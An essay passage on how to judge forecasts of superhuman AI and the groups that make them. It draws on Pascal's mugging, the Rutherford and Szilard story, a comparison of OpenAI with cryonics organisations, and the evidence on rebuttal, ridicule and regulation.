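Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the problem is hard to escape. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of any more life, and she dies that night.

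A theory is reckless if it implies that every swap is worth making, and timid if it implies that even one is not, because refusing that swap means giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most people would stop early. Ten swaps would give the woman about a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the eleventh.

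Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, reviews the main ways to avoid recklessness:

- **Limit how good or bad an outcome can be.** D then can't grow for ever. But a very high limit still lets tiny chances dominate, and under a low one, killing ten billion people might be hardly worse than killing five billion. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they mount up.
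- **Treat very small probabilities as zero.** *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends this whatever the stakes. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and small risks add up. If a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance that their bonfire will start a forest fire, there will probably be a forest fire.
- **Rule out whatever one knows will not happen.** Pascal can keep his wallet if he knows that the mugger has no magic. This is little help with superhuman AI, because people disagree about whether anyone knows that it won't arrive.
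- **Require a gamble only when it is better across the board.** A person must take it only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of benefit, and a better chance of reaching some level. This usually lets people refuse long shots, but not always, once they allow for their uncertainty about the rest of the world.

A critic with limited time can leave this unsettled and begin with a × C, the part of the sum that concerns what people do in pursuit of the vision. In the example, a × C is 10 for the powerful group and 0.02 for the club, so she would look at the powerful group first. If a huge D would reverse that choice, she should ask what evidence there is for p.

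Pascal's mugging is also a poor description of superhuman AI today. The expert forecasts in the last section implied a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. The mugging better describes a fundraiser who says that a donation might lower the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth.

### Judging the argument or the people

Most people can't estimate p for themselves. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski suggested a shortcut in a talk in Zagreb, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes what he calls the inside view asks how they know, weighs their answers, and may be completely convinced after an hour. Someone who takes the outside view ignores their arguments and notices that they live in a remote compound and speak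 in unison, which suggests a cult.

Cegłowski had good reason to distrust his own reaction to arguments. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If almost anyone can persuade him, his being persuaded is only weak evidence that an argument is right.

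He argues against superhuman AI from both points of view. One of his inside arguments is that Stephen Hawking, though much cleverer than a cat, could not have talked an unwilling one into a carrier. Another is that AI was succeeding by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, so a machine could make itself cleverer only by retraining on more data. His outside arguments are about how the belief affects people. He says believers multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, see themselves as lone heroes, and start to behave as they imagine a superintelligence would. His favourite example was Sam Altman, whom he accused of secret political work.

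Cegłowski's outside arguments have held up better than his inside ones. The people whose ambitions worried him have since acquired far more power. His inside arguments are weaker now because an agent that can break into a computer doesn't have to persuade the computer's owner, and because models now help build their successors.

The outside view is useful to someone who can't judge the arguments, since most groups that announced the end of the world were wrong. But as Alexander told O'Neil, it is weak evidence once somebody can examine the claim itself. In Cegłowski's own opening example, physicists in 1945 asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. Studying how the physicists behaved could not have answered that question. They did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

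He says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas people today understand minds about as well as alchemists understood matter. This poor understanding is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, and an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is sure there won't be one, because without a theory nobody can calculate the margin of safety.

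### Rutherford, Szilard and the atomic bomber

Odd people have sometimes been right when eminent ones were wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking moonshine. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, reported that experiments had proved the idea to be moonshine. In other accounts, Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available, though he also doubted that atomic energy would ever be worth selling.

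Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech. ANS's *Anniversary* dates his answer to the next day. He later recalled crossing Southampton Row when it occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons for every one it absorbed. Each neutron could split another atom, so the number would double at every step, and forty steps would split more than a trillion atoms.

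Szilard did not look promising to outsiders. He had never worked in nuclear physics, he had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells, and he couldn't name the element that would sustain a chain reaction. When he wanted to test a large mass of beryllium, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

In a post on Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds that most of Szilard's 1934 patent describes a device that wouldn't work. The device relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and one of its beryllium reactions would have absorbed energy. A commenter replies that Rutherford himself had proposed such clusters in 1920. Wellerstein still thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent before anyone knew about fission.

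When chemists in Berlin discovered fission in uranium in late 1938, Leo Szilard was years ahead of most physicists in seeing what it made possible. Others still doubted that a chain reaction would work, though the first one ran on 2 December 1942. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats a story about Enrico Fermi. When Isidor Rabi asked for his opinion of a chain reaction, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. That estimate allowed Rabi to object that 10 per cent was not remote when people might die of it, which he could not have done if Fermi had only said "Nuts!"

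Rutherford's remark would have been more useful if he had said what would change his mind, such as an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. Anyone who relied on him would then have known in 1939 to reconsider.

Nuclear physics also inspired confident visions that failed. In 1946 the United States began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that would be able to stay in the air for days. A reactor heavy enough to be safe for the crew was hard to fit into an aeroplane. The government spent about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Far more people have heard of Szilard than of the bomber, so the eccentrics people remember are mostly the ones who were right.

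The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) suggests a way to tell serious forecasts from empty ones. He complains that when he doubts predictions of superhuman AI, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He calls such a machine magical because nobody will say what it couldn't do, so nothing could refute the claims about it. Szilard's idea could be refuted, since it would fail if no element behaved as he hoped.

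Sceptics should take the same risk, as Brooks did in 2017 when he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student who had studied programming for a month. His claim is no longer true.

### Five signs

A critic can learn a good deal about a group without knowing whether its forecast is true. Its money and its access to power help her to estimate a. What it demands now, and whether it is ready to sacrifice living people for the promised future, help her to estimate C. Its response to criticism suggests how soon it will notice its mistakes. OpenAI and the cryonics organisations make a useful comparison:

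| Sign | OpenAI | Cryonics organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year | Fees and life insurance from a few thousand members |
| Access to power | Its chief executive advises legislators | Very little |
| Demands now | Capital, electricity, data and favourable rules | Payment from people who want to be frozen |
| Sacrifice of present people | Contract workers suffered, but cheap labour may explain it | Two early organisations let their patients thaw |
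| Response to criticism | It shelved a model after safety tests, but opposed a safety bill | Supporters can always say that revival will come later |

Cryonics looks worse to outsiders because its customers pay to have their bodies or heads frozen. Its central promise is also close to what Brooks calls magic. But hardly anyone outside the movement bears the cost, so most critics can leave it to journalists and consumer-protection officials.

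OpenAI deserves more scrutiny. Its money and influence don't make it wicked, any more than a large oil company's do. The evidence so far is mixed, so it is worth watching how the company responds to criticism.

If a group is willing to kill people, the police should investigate it, however it scores on the other four signs. Aum Shinrikyo had murdered a critic and his family more than five years before its subway attack.

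### Which responses work?

Ignoring a group works best when it has no audience. Once its claims have reached the public, leaving them unanswered does harm. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch reported six experiments in which 1,773 people encountered a science denier's arguments, mostly against vaccination. The arguments did the most damage when nobody answered them. Correcting the facts or exposing the denier's misleading techniques reduced the damage.

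Ridicule has some evidence in its favour. Gábor Orosz and colleagues found in 2016 that mocking believers in a conspiracy theory slightly reduced Hungarian participants' belief in it, as did rational argument, whereas appeals to sympathy for the theory's targets did not. But the study measured the effect on an audience, not on the people being mocked. Researchers laughed at believers in superhuman AI for years, but the believers still found investors. People who joined in the laughter may also find it embarrassing to change their minds when the evidence changes.

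Technical rebuttal can persuade even believers. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered the particular evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. However, the model could draw on established facts about the past, and there are no such facts about whether superhuman AI will arrive.

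A rebuttal of a forecast can also go out of date. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, but METR's measurements of AI time horizons have since provided some. Kelly also argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. For example, a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. This is still a fair objection to ranking all minds on one scale, but a machine could outperform people at nearly all intellectual work even if no such scale exists.

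Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. Scientists also need experiments, and cells take time to grow however clever the scientist is. This is a reason to expect some of the promised benefits to come later than enthusiasts predict, even if superhuman AI is built.

People can investigate what a company is doing without forecasting the future of its technology. The American company Theranos said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Early in 2015 the physician John Ioannidis complained that it had published almost nothing that other scientists could check, but the company carried on. That October John Carreyrou of *The Wall Street Journal*, helped by former employees, reported that it was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. Inspectors then found serious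 faults in its laboratory, and Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Carreyrou's evidence about what the company was doing achieved more than general doubts about its science, though one famous success doesn't show how often such investigations work.

Regulation can work without anyone changing their mind, as deposit insurance did for American banks. Drug law is an even closer parallel. From 1962, American manufacturers had to show that a medicine was effective as well as safe. Officials reviewed some 3,400 products already on sale and found more than 1,000 ineffective. Under such a law, the seller of the diabetes herb has to produce trials, and nobody has to decide whether he is a crank. However, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by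 more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained.

Similar rules for AI could make a lender explain why its program refused a loan, or make a laboratory pay for the damage when its agents break into somebody's servers. Believers and sceptics could both support these rules. But compensation is no use if a machine kills everyone, so anyone who takes that danger seriously will also want rules that stop some machines from being built. To decide how strict those rules should be, legislators will still have to estimate p.
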